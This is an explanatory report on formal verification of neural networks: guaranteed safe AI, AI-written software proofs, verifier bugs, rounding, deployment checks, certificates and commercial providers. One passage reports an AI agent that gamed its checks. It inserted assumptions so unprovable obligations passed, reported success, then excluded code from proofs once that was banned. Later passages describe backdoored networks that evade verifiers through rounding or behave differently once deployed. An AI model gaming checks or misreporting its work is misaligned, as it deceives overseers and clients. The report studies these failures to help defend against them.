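Dalrymple and co-authors generalised this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced from three components:

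- A **world model** describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification within the world model.

The guarantee can be probabilistic, but it is only as reliable as the world model. If a verifier limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall risk could still be about 1%, and a better verifier would barely reduce it.

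Andrew Dickson centred his criticism on this dependence in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A mathematical proof concerns symbols, and it cannot establish that those symbols match the world. The dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve human bodies and societies that are too complex to model accurately. Even with good equations, a prediction needs detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody can take for a person's body. Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

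Dalrymple and co-authors had anticipated part of this. They say that the model of the world need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Where feasible, they want the model to overstate the range of what could happen. For the bus, if nobody knows how slippery the road is, the proof can assume brakes of only 1 m/s² and require 53 metres to stop, without an exact theory of tyres.

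AI systems may also learn the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model from experience while building a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods for measuring how far such simplifications depart from what the agent observes. However, Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or predicted motion can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates.

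The replies work well for engineered systems whose worst behaviour somebody can bound, but they are much weaker for the cases Dickson emphasises. A cautious model of braking slows the bus somewhat, whereas a cautious model of how a new molecule affects every human body would rule out almost any molecule. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks practical for vehicles and power networks long before it could cover AI that gives open-ended advice about biology.

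The largest public effort in this direction is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning capabilities the approach would need, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, as of June 2026, lists that strand as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot". The programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and physical infrastructure.

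ARIA still funds more than 20 theory projects, including one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates. These projects are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, which other teams are meant to turn into working tools. A separate strand covers applications, and ARIA mentioned energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications in its earlier call for proposals for that strand. Clients can't yet buy a guaranteed safe system from the programme. The languages may be its most useful product, since a provider could use them without adopting the whole proposal.

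### AI now writes proofs for ordinary software

Monitors, filters and checkers are ordinary programs, which used to be extremely slow to verify. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that formal verification no longer needs years of expert effort. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a property covering all inputs up to a set size. The AI model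 Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's small proof checker confirmed them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

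Each proof guarantees that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, under these conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread and includes all its libraries in one file.
- It runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux and the hardware behave as the model describes.

Few users meet all of these conditions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library at run time. The security firms Zellic and V12 have since produced a proof for a complete x86 program, though it assumes one specific processor. Code for x86 is harder to analyse. One text-comparison routine has 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V setting and 316 in the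 x86 version the firms had to verify.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because most of the new proofs establish a weaker property. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would pass most of the new proofs. In one case, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to its published standard. Even allowing for the weaker property, writing proofs is far less of an obstacle than it was.

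Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the specification is now the harder part. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows what can go wrong. At the German security company secunet, Philipp had AI agents write cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. A person gave strategic directions and reviewed the results. The prover proved all 49,280 proof obligations, the statements it had to establish, but the software still contained serious defects.

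One defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys, and every obligation still passed because none covered the order of the fields. When Philipp tested the program against a standard implementation, the two computers connected but the first encrypted message failed. Another defect, in an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, made the program encode two bits at a time at every security setting, which is correct only for the smallest. Test data for the larger settings exposed the error.

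For both programs, the agents had proved only that the code could not fail while running, for example by reading outside its memory. Philipp reserved proofs of correct results for simpler components such as hash functions. The defects therefore do not show that the prover was wrong, but they do show that a client can learn little about the code it is getting from a large count of proved obligations.

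The agent also cheated by inserting statements that told the prover to assume obligations it could not prove, then reporting success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but the agent then began excluding code from the proof in many places. Some exclusions were legitimate, so an automatic ban wasn't possible. A client should ask for a list of every assumption and exclusion in an AI-written proof.

### Why this does not reach the weights

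AI-written proofs make the designs in this section more practical. An agent could plausibly write and verify the payment filter or the bus monitor, if a person checks the specification. It could also prove that the program that runs a neural network never crashes and multiplies the stored numbers correctly.

That last proof would still hold if someone replaced all the weights with random ones, so it can't show that the model behaves safely. Proofs about ordinary software follow the structure that programmers put there. For example, a loop has a purpose, and the prover can state what stays true each time the loop repeats. A large language model has no such known structure for an AI that writes proofs to follow.

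AI can help build better network verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck, but verifying a chatbot still takes too much computation, and there is still no suitable property to prove. Until researchers overcome both obstacles, a proof about the surrounding code can limit what a model's outputs can do, but it doesn't establish what the model will output.

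## Checking that a proof can be relied on

When a verifier reports a counterexample, the client can run the network on it and see whether the property fails. A false "proved" result gives the client nothing comparable to test. The verifier may contain a bug, its arithmetic may differ from the deployed network's, or the proof may apply to a different model file from the one deployed. Each of these faults needs its own check, even if the property is well chosen.

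### How often verifiers are wrong

The 2026 competition penalised eight of its 13 tools for wrong answers in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they arose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661), 16 other benchmarks (294) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three other benchmarks (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
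| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out, and the competition accepted none of them. Such a bug wastes time, but a client would notice it on the first run. A false proof is far more dangerous, and the published totals do not show how many of NeuralSAT's or nnenum's errors were false proofs.

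The totals can also miss errors. For most benchmarks the organisers don't know the right answers, so they accept a "proved" result unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list 204 accepted "proved" results from SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling and whose developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". A client therefore can't conclude from a low error count that a tool is sound.

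### Tests with known answers

A better test uses properties whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks, each built from a 3-SAT formula much as in the hardness proof described earlier. Half the formulas are solvable, and a network has a counterexample only if its formula is solvable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave correct results for all 100 in 2026. But these networks have a single hidden layer and only simple operations, so they can't expose bugs in how a verifier handles the more complicated layers of an image classifier.

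In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) covered more types of layer by training networks with deliberate flaws. For each flaw, they picked a point near the edge of the allowed input set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the flaws that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Each counterexample disproves the property being checked, so any verifier that claims to prove that property must contain a bug.

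The test exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on units, each "proved" the same ten false properties. All ten involved average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. Both tools used a library called auto_LiRPA, which treated neighbouring windows as if they never overlapped. When they did overlap, it computed bounds for a different network without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

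Running a second verifier would not have caught this error if the client had picked the two tools that shared the bug. PyRAT, which did not have the bug, proved none of the ten properties. The Knight and Leveson experiment showed that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, and sharing a library makes this more likely. A client who wants a second opinion should ask which libraries each tool uses.

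The third faulty verifier was the 2023 version of Marabou, which reported 29 false properties as proved, 19 of them on vision transformers. In that year's competition it had reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as proved, and the organisers later found this result unsound. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it used an external solver, but nobody has confirmed the cause. ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026 may be genuine, but Marabou's history is a good reason to test ACT on transformers with planted counterexamples before relying on it.

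Clients can ask for a similar test on their own kind of network. The provider trains a small network with the same types of layer, plants some counterexamples, and runs the verifier with the settings it will use for the real job. The client should keep the planted points secret and mix in properties with no planted flaw so that the provider can't guess the answers.

A check that takes less computation compares the verifier's internal bounds with real runs of the network. In the earlier two-input example, the verifier calculates that z₁ lies between −2 and 2. If any allowed input produces a z₁ of 2.1, the bounds are wrong, even if the final property is true. This kind of check, which is built into ACT, can reveal a bug without finding a counterexample, but it may miss bounds that are wrong only for rare inputs.

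### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round after almost every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a car's controller brakes if the sum of 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 exceeds 1.00. The exact sum is 1.008, so the car should brake. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01 and the car brakes, but if it starts with 1.00, each addition rounds back to 1.00 and the car doesn't brake.

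- Adding from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00. Adding the last 0.004 gives 1.00 again, so the car does not brake.
- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008. Adding 1.00 then gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01, so the car brakes.

Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.00000005 to 1 twice gives 1, but adding the two small terms together first gives a total slightly above 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version or the number of inputs processed together.

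Rounding can reverse a decision only when the exact result is close to the limit, so the best protection is a proof with a margin. When a unit adds n products, the rounding error is at most about

n × u × S,

where S is the sum of the products' absolute sizes and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. This holds for any order of addition. For 32-bit numbers, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With n = 1,000 and S = 100, the error is at most 0.006, so a margin of 0.1 is ample for that unit. For 16-bit numbers, u is about 0.0005, and the error could be as large as 50. Errors also pass from layer to layer, so the provider has to calculate the total for the whole network.

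Attackers can exploit rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched close to the decision boundary of ordinary trained networks and found inputs for which a complete verifier had certified robustness that the running network did not have. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to a network, a hidden trigger that changes its decision, and the verifier missed it because of rounding in its own calculations. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeated that attack, but they expected other attacks to be possible.

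Some verifiers now round their bounds outwards so that the bounds always contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute the exact result. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack.

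A client who trained the network in-house has little reason to fear a planted flaw of this kind, but one who bought it from someone else should be more careful. In both cases, the provider should state which arithmetic the proof covers. If it covers real-number arithmetic, the client also needs an error bound for the deployment hardware that is smaller than the proved margin.

The competition's rules had to address the same problem. In earlier years, they allowed counterexamples to fall outside the stated limits by a small tolerance. If a property held for every x up to 1 but failed at 1.00001, one tool could prove it while another earned points for "refuting" it.

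Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output breaks the property, they penalise any tool that reported a proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the input still earns its points, but no other tool loses any. The stricter rule for inputs may have added to the penalties above, because a tool can lose points by rounding a counterexample to just outside the set.

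Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that whether a borderline counterexample is valid can depend on numerical details. A client should therefore treat a property that holds only by a very small margin as undecided, even if the verifier proved it.

### From the verified file to the deployed network

A correct proof does not cover a product that runs a different network from the one verified. This can happen without an obvious mistake, because engineers routinely change a network between training and deployment.

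Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, can invalidate a proof. Suppose a network computes 0.7x for x between 0 and 10, and a verifier has proved that the output never exceeds 7.2. If quantisation rounds the weight to the nearest quarter, 0.75, the output can reach 7.5. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss the problem because the two versions give similar outputs for most inputs.

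The most direct check is to verify the quantised network. If the verifier can't handle it, the provider can instead bound the difference between the original and quantised outputs. If the original output never exceeds 2.3 and the two never differ by more than 0.1, the quantised output never exceeds 2.4. The bound covers every allowed input, so it also gives a developer stronger evidence for EASA's objective on conversion than comparing the two networks on test data.

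Other changes need different checks:

| Change | How a failure shows itself | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantisation | Outputs shift, often only near a limit | Verify the quantised version, or bound the difference |
| Compilation | Outputs differ between the verified file and the device | Reproducible build, then verify or compare the compiled version |
| Preprocessing | Outputs look plausible but are wrong for the real input | Include preprocessing in the proof and fingerprint its settings |
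| Retraining | The file's fingerprint changes | Block the new file until the verifier has run again |

A hash, or fingerprint, is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight changes the code. The proof report should record the hashes of the network, the property file and any settings, and the device can block any network whose hash is not on the approved list. A matching hash shows that the file is the same, but the hardware may still process it differently.

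Compilation turns the network file into a program for a particular chip, so the two files have different hashes, and comparing them cannot show that the program came from the verified network. In a reproducible build, the same source files and tools always produce an identical program, so an independent engineer can repeat the build and confirm that the program on the device came from that network. This does not show that the compiler translated the network correctly. A compiler may merge layers, reorder additions or replace a smooth function with an approximation. To check the translation, the developer needs a proof about the compiled program, or at least a comparison of the network and the program on many inputs, including some near the limits.

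Preprocessing is easy to overlook because it is often stored outside the network file. In the vancomycin study, the specification loads the averages and scales for the five patient measurements from separate files. If a hospital's software used different values, the network would receive the wrong inputs and the guarantee would no longer apply, even though the network's hash would still match. For a camera, swapping the red and blue channels or using a different resizing method can have the same effect.

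### Proof certificates

A buyer would not need to trust the verifier's code if someone proved it correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one part of the verifier VeRAPAk, using Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. The proof covers every future run of that part. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a whole mature verifier correct as close to infeasible.

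The alternative is for the verifier to write out a proof certificate for each result, which a small checker then confirms. For the earlier two-input network and the property y ≤ 2.5, a certificate could list the three final cases and the limits that settle each one:

- If z₁ < 0, then y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
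- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases leave no gap and that each sum is correct. Its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers, and most of the complicated code is in those two steps.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof certificates to the verifier Marabou. The certificate checker goes through the tree of cases and adds up inequalities without division, which makes it less prone to rounding errors. If rounding has caused Marabou to wrongly report a property as proved, the check fails at one of the final cases and the user is warned. In tests on ACAS Xu, Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases with little extra time.

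Certificates for harder problems can be huge, because each final case needs its own entry. No general method for keeping them short is known, and finding one would settle a famous open question in complexity theory. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), certificates also greatly increase memory use, and the verifier has to switch off some optimisations because the certificate format can't record them.

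Removing unnecessary steps makes a proof smaller and faster to check. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut proof size by 37–82% on average and checking time by 30–88%. Another approach, still in development, is to prove the property for a smaller network, then prove that the smaller network's outputs enclose those of the original.

The proof checker must be trustworthy too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses rounded arithmetic. To address these weaknesses, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a new version written in Imandra, a programming language with its own prover, and proves it correct, including the mathematics behind adding up inequalities. An earlier design paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker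 for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), proposed exact arithmetic and several checking modes, because greater reliability usually means slower checking. Exact arithmetic removes the verifier's rounding errors but not those in the deployed network.

Only a few verifiers can produce certificates, and larger proof systems don't always use them. For example, Sirman and colleagues' Rocq proof relies on Marabou's result without checking it. They hope to add certificates and point to SMTCoq, which uses a verified checker to replay other solvers' results inside Rocq.

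The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually. They already require a tool that reports a counterexample to supply a valid input, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply any evidence. With certificates, they could reject a false proof even when no other tool could find a counterexample, and SobolBox could no longer earn points by guessing.

### Tool qualification

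In aviation, a developer also has to convince the certification authority that the verifier is suitable for its intended use. DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, RTCA's DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), gives the details and has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

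The strictest tool qualification levels (TQLs) apply to tools that write part of the flight software and could therefore introduce an error. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the software is at level A or B and the developer uses the proof to justify dropping other activities, such as a separate review. EASA does not yet accept machine learning at levels A and B, so TQL-5 should be enough for now.

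At TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool must do in this project and shows by testing that it does so on the computers the project will use. For a network verifier, that description should cover the supported layers, number formats and kinds of property, and any known limitations. An entry for average pooling, tested with both separate and overlapping windows, could have exposed the auto_LiRPA bug. Benchmarks with known answers suit these tests well. But no set of tests can show that a verifier is always sound, so a developer who claims credit under DO-333 also has to justify the mathematical method.

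Qualifying a tool at TQL-4 also calls for requirements for the tool and evidence of how its makers developed and tested it. Research groups rarely keep such records. Vibecheck, an AI-written tool, had no penalised answers in 2026, but its developers would probably have to produce much of this evidence after building it.

Qualification applies to one version of a tool in one environment. Verifiers change often, and an update or a new graphics processor means reviewing the evidence and often repeating tests. Certificates could reduce this work. If a qualified checker uses them to confirm every result, the verifier itself should not need qualification. The provider could then use the newest verifier on each job and keep the same small checker for years.

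## What a verification provider can deliver

A provider can deliver exact statements about one version of a network, each with a result (proved, refuted or undecided) and evidence that others can check. The client still has to use these results, along with facts about the rest of the product, to show that the product is safe enough.

### An engagement from start to finish

MathWorks' *AI Verification* includes a nine-step ACAS Xu example that can serve as a rough template. It begins by exploring the networks and checking their robustness, and ends with requirements for a simulated system that contains them. A commercial engagement also needs an agreement on access to the model, an independent check, and points at which to stop spending money:

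| Stage | Input from the client | Output | Reason to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility review | Network design, list of inputs, hazard | Trial results, cost estimate | Another safeguard is enough, or the trial bounds are hopelessly loose |
| Properties | Hazard analysis, operating ranges | Signed properties in words and symbols | Nobody can state the requirement precisely |
| Access to weights | Model file, preprocessing settings | File hashes, agreed place to run the verifier | The client can neither share the weights nor host the verifier |
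| Search for counterexamples | Judgement on whether each one matters | Counterexamples, or a record of the search | A counterexample makes that property's proof run pointless |
| Proof runs | Time limit | Result and best bound for each property | Time runs out and the bounds have stopped improving |
| Repair by retraining | Training data, acceptance tests | New network | Ordinary performance falls below the acceptance limit |
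| Independent check | Access for a second engineer | Confirmed results, or a list of discrepancies | Nobody can explain a discrepancy |
| Report | Evidence for each assumption | Signed report | Nobody can support an assumption |
| Repeat verification | Each new model file | Updated report | The new version fails a property that the old one met |

A hypothetical company makes warehouse hoists. Its network reads the distance d from the hook to the upper stop (in metres), the current speed v, the load m (in kilograms) and the position r of the operator's lever. It outputs a commanded speed u in metres per second, with upward speeds positive. The main hazard is that the hook hits the upper stop fast enough to break the rope.

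The provider first asks whether something else already prevents the hazard. A limit switch cuts the power near the top, but the client's assessor wants evidence that the switch is not the only protection, so a proof is still useful.

Next, the provider tries its verifier on the network, which can take longer than a client expects. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) reports substantial effort to install tools, connect them to the network and run them on the available computers. It also found that the tools focused on classifiers, whereas the hoist network outputs a number. Its warning that max-pooling layers are typically too complicated to verify is now less convincing, since α,β-CROWN has produced proofs for VGG16, which has such layers.

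The client and provider then agree on three properties. Each covers every value of the inputs it does not mention, within the hoist's operating ranges:

| Property | Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow near the top | If −0.05 ≤ d ≤ 0.5, then u ≤ 0.1 | Refuted | Proved (u is at most 0.08) |
| Lifts when asked | If d ≥ 2 and r ≥ 0.95, then u ≥ 0.2 | Proved | Proved |
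| Slow with heavy loads | If 1,500 ≤ m ≤ 2,000, then −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 | Undecided | Undecided (proved for m ≥ 1,510) |

The first range starts below zero because the position sensor can be wrong by 0.05 metres. The second property is there to catch a network that always outputs zero.

If a client treats its weights as a trade secret, the provider's engineer runs the verifier on the client's computers and records the hash of every file. The weights stay on those computers, but an outsider who wants to repeat the proof will need the same access. A proof certificate does not remove that need, because the program that checks it also has to read the weights.

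*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, by Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, puts formal analysis first and turns to attacks when formal analysis isn't feasible. The hoist maker's provider instead starts by searching for counterexamples, which takes less computation, and soon finds one. When the hook is almost empty and 0.46 metres from the stop, and the lever is fully up, the network commands a speed of 0.17 metres per second. The client confirms that this situation can occur.

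The provider still runs the verifier on the other two properties, so that one round of retraining can address every problem. The contract needs a time limit for these runs. Ladner and colleagues, who develop the verifier CORA, warn that a single property can take several days.

The client repairs the network by adding training examples with light loads near the top, then repeats its acceptance tests. The provider verifies all three properties again, including the one it had already proved. An engineer who took no part in the repair then compares the file hashes and confirms the results with proof certificates or a second verifier.

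### Using the proof in a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. It lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence; the others include experiments, expert judgement and operational data.

The hoist maker's claim is that the hook never hits the upper stop faster than 0.1 metres per second. The proof limits only what the network commands, so the argument also needs to show that the hoist slows down in time. Suppose it travels at up to 1 m/s, responds to a command within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² or better. It then slows to 0.1 m/s within

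1 × 0.1 + (1² − 0.1²)/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.35 metres.

Even if the sensor is wrong by 0.05 metres, the hoist has 0.45 metres to stop. If worn brakes slow it at only 1 m/s², it needs about 0.6 metres and the claim fails, although the proof is still correct. The evidence for the claim is therefore the proof together with brake tests, timing measurements and the sensor's calibration record.

An assessor can use the provider's report in this argument only if it contains:

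- the exact version and hash of the network, the preprocessing settings and the property files
- each property in words and symbols, with the name of the person who approved it
- the result for each property, including the best bound, any counterexample and the time limit
- every assumption, with the test or document that supports it
- the verifier's version, settings, libraries and hardware, and the arithmetic that the proof covers
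- proof certificates if the verifier can produce them, or else a statement that there are none and an account of how the provider checked the results.

Lee and colleagues expect government bodies or accredited third parties to check safety cases for completeness and consistency. The approvals and supporting documents in this list let these reviewers trace an assumption without asking the provider.

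The report should list the heavy-load property as undecided, even though the provider proved it for 98% of the load range. It should give the unproved range (1,500 to 1,510 kilograms) and the best bound there, for example 0.53 m/s. The percentage alone could mislead, because if the warehouse's standard pallet weighs 1,505 kilograms, most heavy lifts fall in the unproved 2%. The client could cap the speed for those loads with a line of ordinary code, without another proof run.

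Summary figures for many properties need the same care. Suppose a provider proves 60 out of 100 properties, refutes 10 and leaves 30 undecided. It could truthfully report that it proved 60%, that it proved 86% of those it settled, or that it found no counterexample for 90%. Readers need all three counts to judge which of these percentages matters.

Calling the hoist "verified safe" would overstate the results even if the provider had proved all three properties, because no property covers a worn rope or a person standing under the load. The provider could accurately state, "Version 14 of the network never commands more than 0.1 m/s upwards when the measured distance to the upper stop is 0.5 metres or less, for all speeds, loads and lever positions in the stated ranges." A customer can check this statement against the intended use.

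Marketing often omits these limits. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* presents the tool as able to verify that a road-sign network will work as intended in rain or low light, but a proof can cover only a mathematical description of rain, applied to particular pictures. A more careful slide from Numalis, a French company that sells a competing tool, divides a network's possible outputs for a disturbed image into those "guaranteed to classify as runway" and those "not guaranteed" to.

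When the client changes the network, the provider can reuse the hoist's property files and scripts, so repeating the verification should take far less staff time than the original work. If the machine has changed, the provider also needs to review the properties, since a new motor that responds more slowly would invalidate the stopping calculation. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice. A client using such a model needs a contract that lets it keep the verified version or at least requires a warning before any change.

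### Who offers this now

University teams built 11 of the 13 tools entered in the 2026 competition. CEA-List entered PyRAT with Université Paris-Saclay, and an unaffiliated developer built Agate. Safe Intelligence, Numalis and MathWorks entered no tools of their own, so a buyer can't use the results to compare their products. Safe Intelligence and MathWorks helped pay for the competition's computing, but the organisers publish the scripts and results, so outsiders can check for favouritism.

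Safe Intelligence is a London company founded in 2021 by Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College. It sells a platform and command-line tools for verifying models and for "robustification", or making them less fragile. According to Startups Magazine's *Safe Intelligence raises £4M to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI*, the tools handle neural networks and decision trees for images and tabular data, and an early-access programme adds hands-on support. The company raised £4.15 million in 2025 from Amadeus Capital Partners and two other investors. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, mentions work with partners on lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft but names no customer.

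The company has reported validating image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, according to a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The profile describes the method as using Hölder optimisation to check rotation, scaling and shifts of an image, and as provably sound only under specified conditions. Such optimisation generally relies on a limit on how quickly the output can change between sampled points, and too low a limit could hide a failure. A buyer should ask for the conditions in writing and for evidence that they hold for the network in question.

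Safe Intelligence does not offer proofs for chatbots. Its chief executive, Steven Willmott, writes in *Spec27*, a launch note for the company's product for AI agents, that formal verification techniques for images and tables "don't translate well" to applications built on language models. One reason is that the tester often has no access to the model, so the product generates test cases from a specification instead. In a talk on the same approach, *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With a Brain the Size of a Planet*, Willmott (2026) gives the example of a support agent that must never offer a discount above 10%, and concedes that it is hard to be certain from testing that an agent never breaks such a rule.

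CEA-List has developed PyRAT since 2019. The tool reads several common model formats, including ONNX and Keras, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), and supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. It came third in the 2026 competition. It is closed-source but free for academic research.

CEA-List has the best list of named users. Technip Energies used PyRAT to assess a network that detects anomalies on offshore drilling platforms, Renault used it for images of welds, and Airbus used it for drone collision avoidance. *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022) says Technip Energies asked the laboratory for help, then became a partner in developing the tool, which also received support from the Confiance.ai research project. This looks more like joint research than buying a finished service. CEA-List has also used AIMOS, a testing tool, on Renault's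 weld images and 45 ACAS Xu networks from Airbus, so a buyer would need to ask which results from those projects were proofs.

Numalis, founded in Montpellier in 2015, sells a verifier called Saimple. An undated company presentation lists 23 full-time staff. Saimple analyses neural networks, decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, and Numalis is still researching support for language. According to its *Licensing and services*, the company also helps clients define robustness requirements and assesses their models.

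Numalis has raised €5 million from investors including a fund of the French armed forces ministry, the missile maker MBDA and the investment arm of the aerospace group Safran. MBDA has been a partner since 2020, which is reasonable evidence of industrial use. However, a Numalis report on an MBDA system would come from a company that MBDA partly owns. Numalis also contributes to the ISO/IEC 24029 standards that its tool follows, so it knows them well but benefits when contracts cite them.

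MathWorks offers verification through its *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox*, an add-on to its commercial engineering software, MATLAB. The library computes output bounds and checks robustness, and a separate package lets users run α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning verifier, on PyTorch and ONNX networks. The library shows about 3,000 downloads, but these may include students following tutorials. The company also demonstrates a certification workflow for a classifier of runway signs, built around its kit for qualifying tools under aviation standards, though a regulator's approval would require much more.

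University groups have the strongest public results but offer little resembling a service. Their tools may need extra licences: α,β-CROWN uses the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems, and CORA and NNV need MATLAB. The newer n2v is fully open-source. Some tools are narrow, such as Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units. Much of the funding is public. Ladner and colleagues, for example, acknowledge grants from the US Air Force, DARPA, the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. A client who relies on such a tool should find out who will fix bugs after the student who wrote it leaves.

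Aerospace firms can also do the work in-house. Collins Aerospace has published the bearing-life network described earlier. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of the network's competition properties, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. For networks of that size, a firm with the right engineers may need only existing tools. Little public information exists about aerospace firms' other in-house proofs, but the links between Airbus and CEA-List and between MBDA and Numalis suggest that large manufacturers still want outside help.

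Two other kinds of business are easy to confuse with these providers. The first verifies ordinary software. TrustInSoft, for example, sells a tool that proves code is free of defects such as buffer overflows, and Thales uses it for avionics communications, according to eeNews Europe's *TrustInSoft supports Thales avionics communications cybersecurity*. The tool could check the code that runs a neural network but not the decisions the network makes. The second does general AI auditing, which may cover a company's documents, risk controls and test results without proving anything about a model.

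### Licence, consultancy, certifier or laboratory

The form of supply affects who can rely on the result. The table describes typical arrangements, which a contract can change:

| Form | Independence | Access to secret weights | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool licence | Low, because the client checks its own network | Weights can stay with the client | Mostly the client's |
| Consultancy | Moderate, but the client pays and may offer more work | Provider needs a copy or works on site | As the contract states, often with a cap |
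| Accredited certifier | Highest, if it did not design or repair the network | Certifier needs access or must witness the runs | Certifier answers for its own assessment, the manufacturer for the product |
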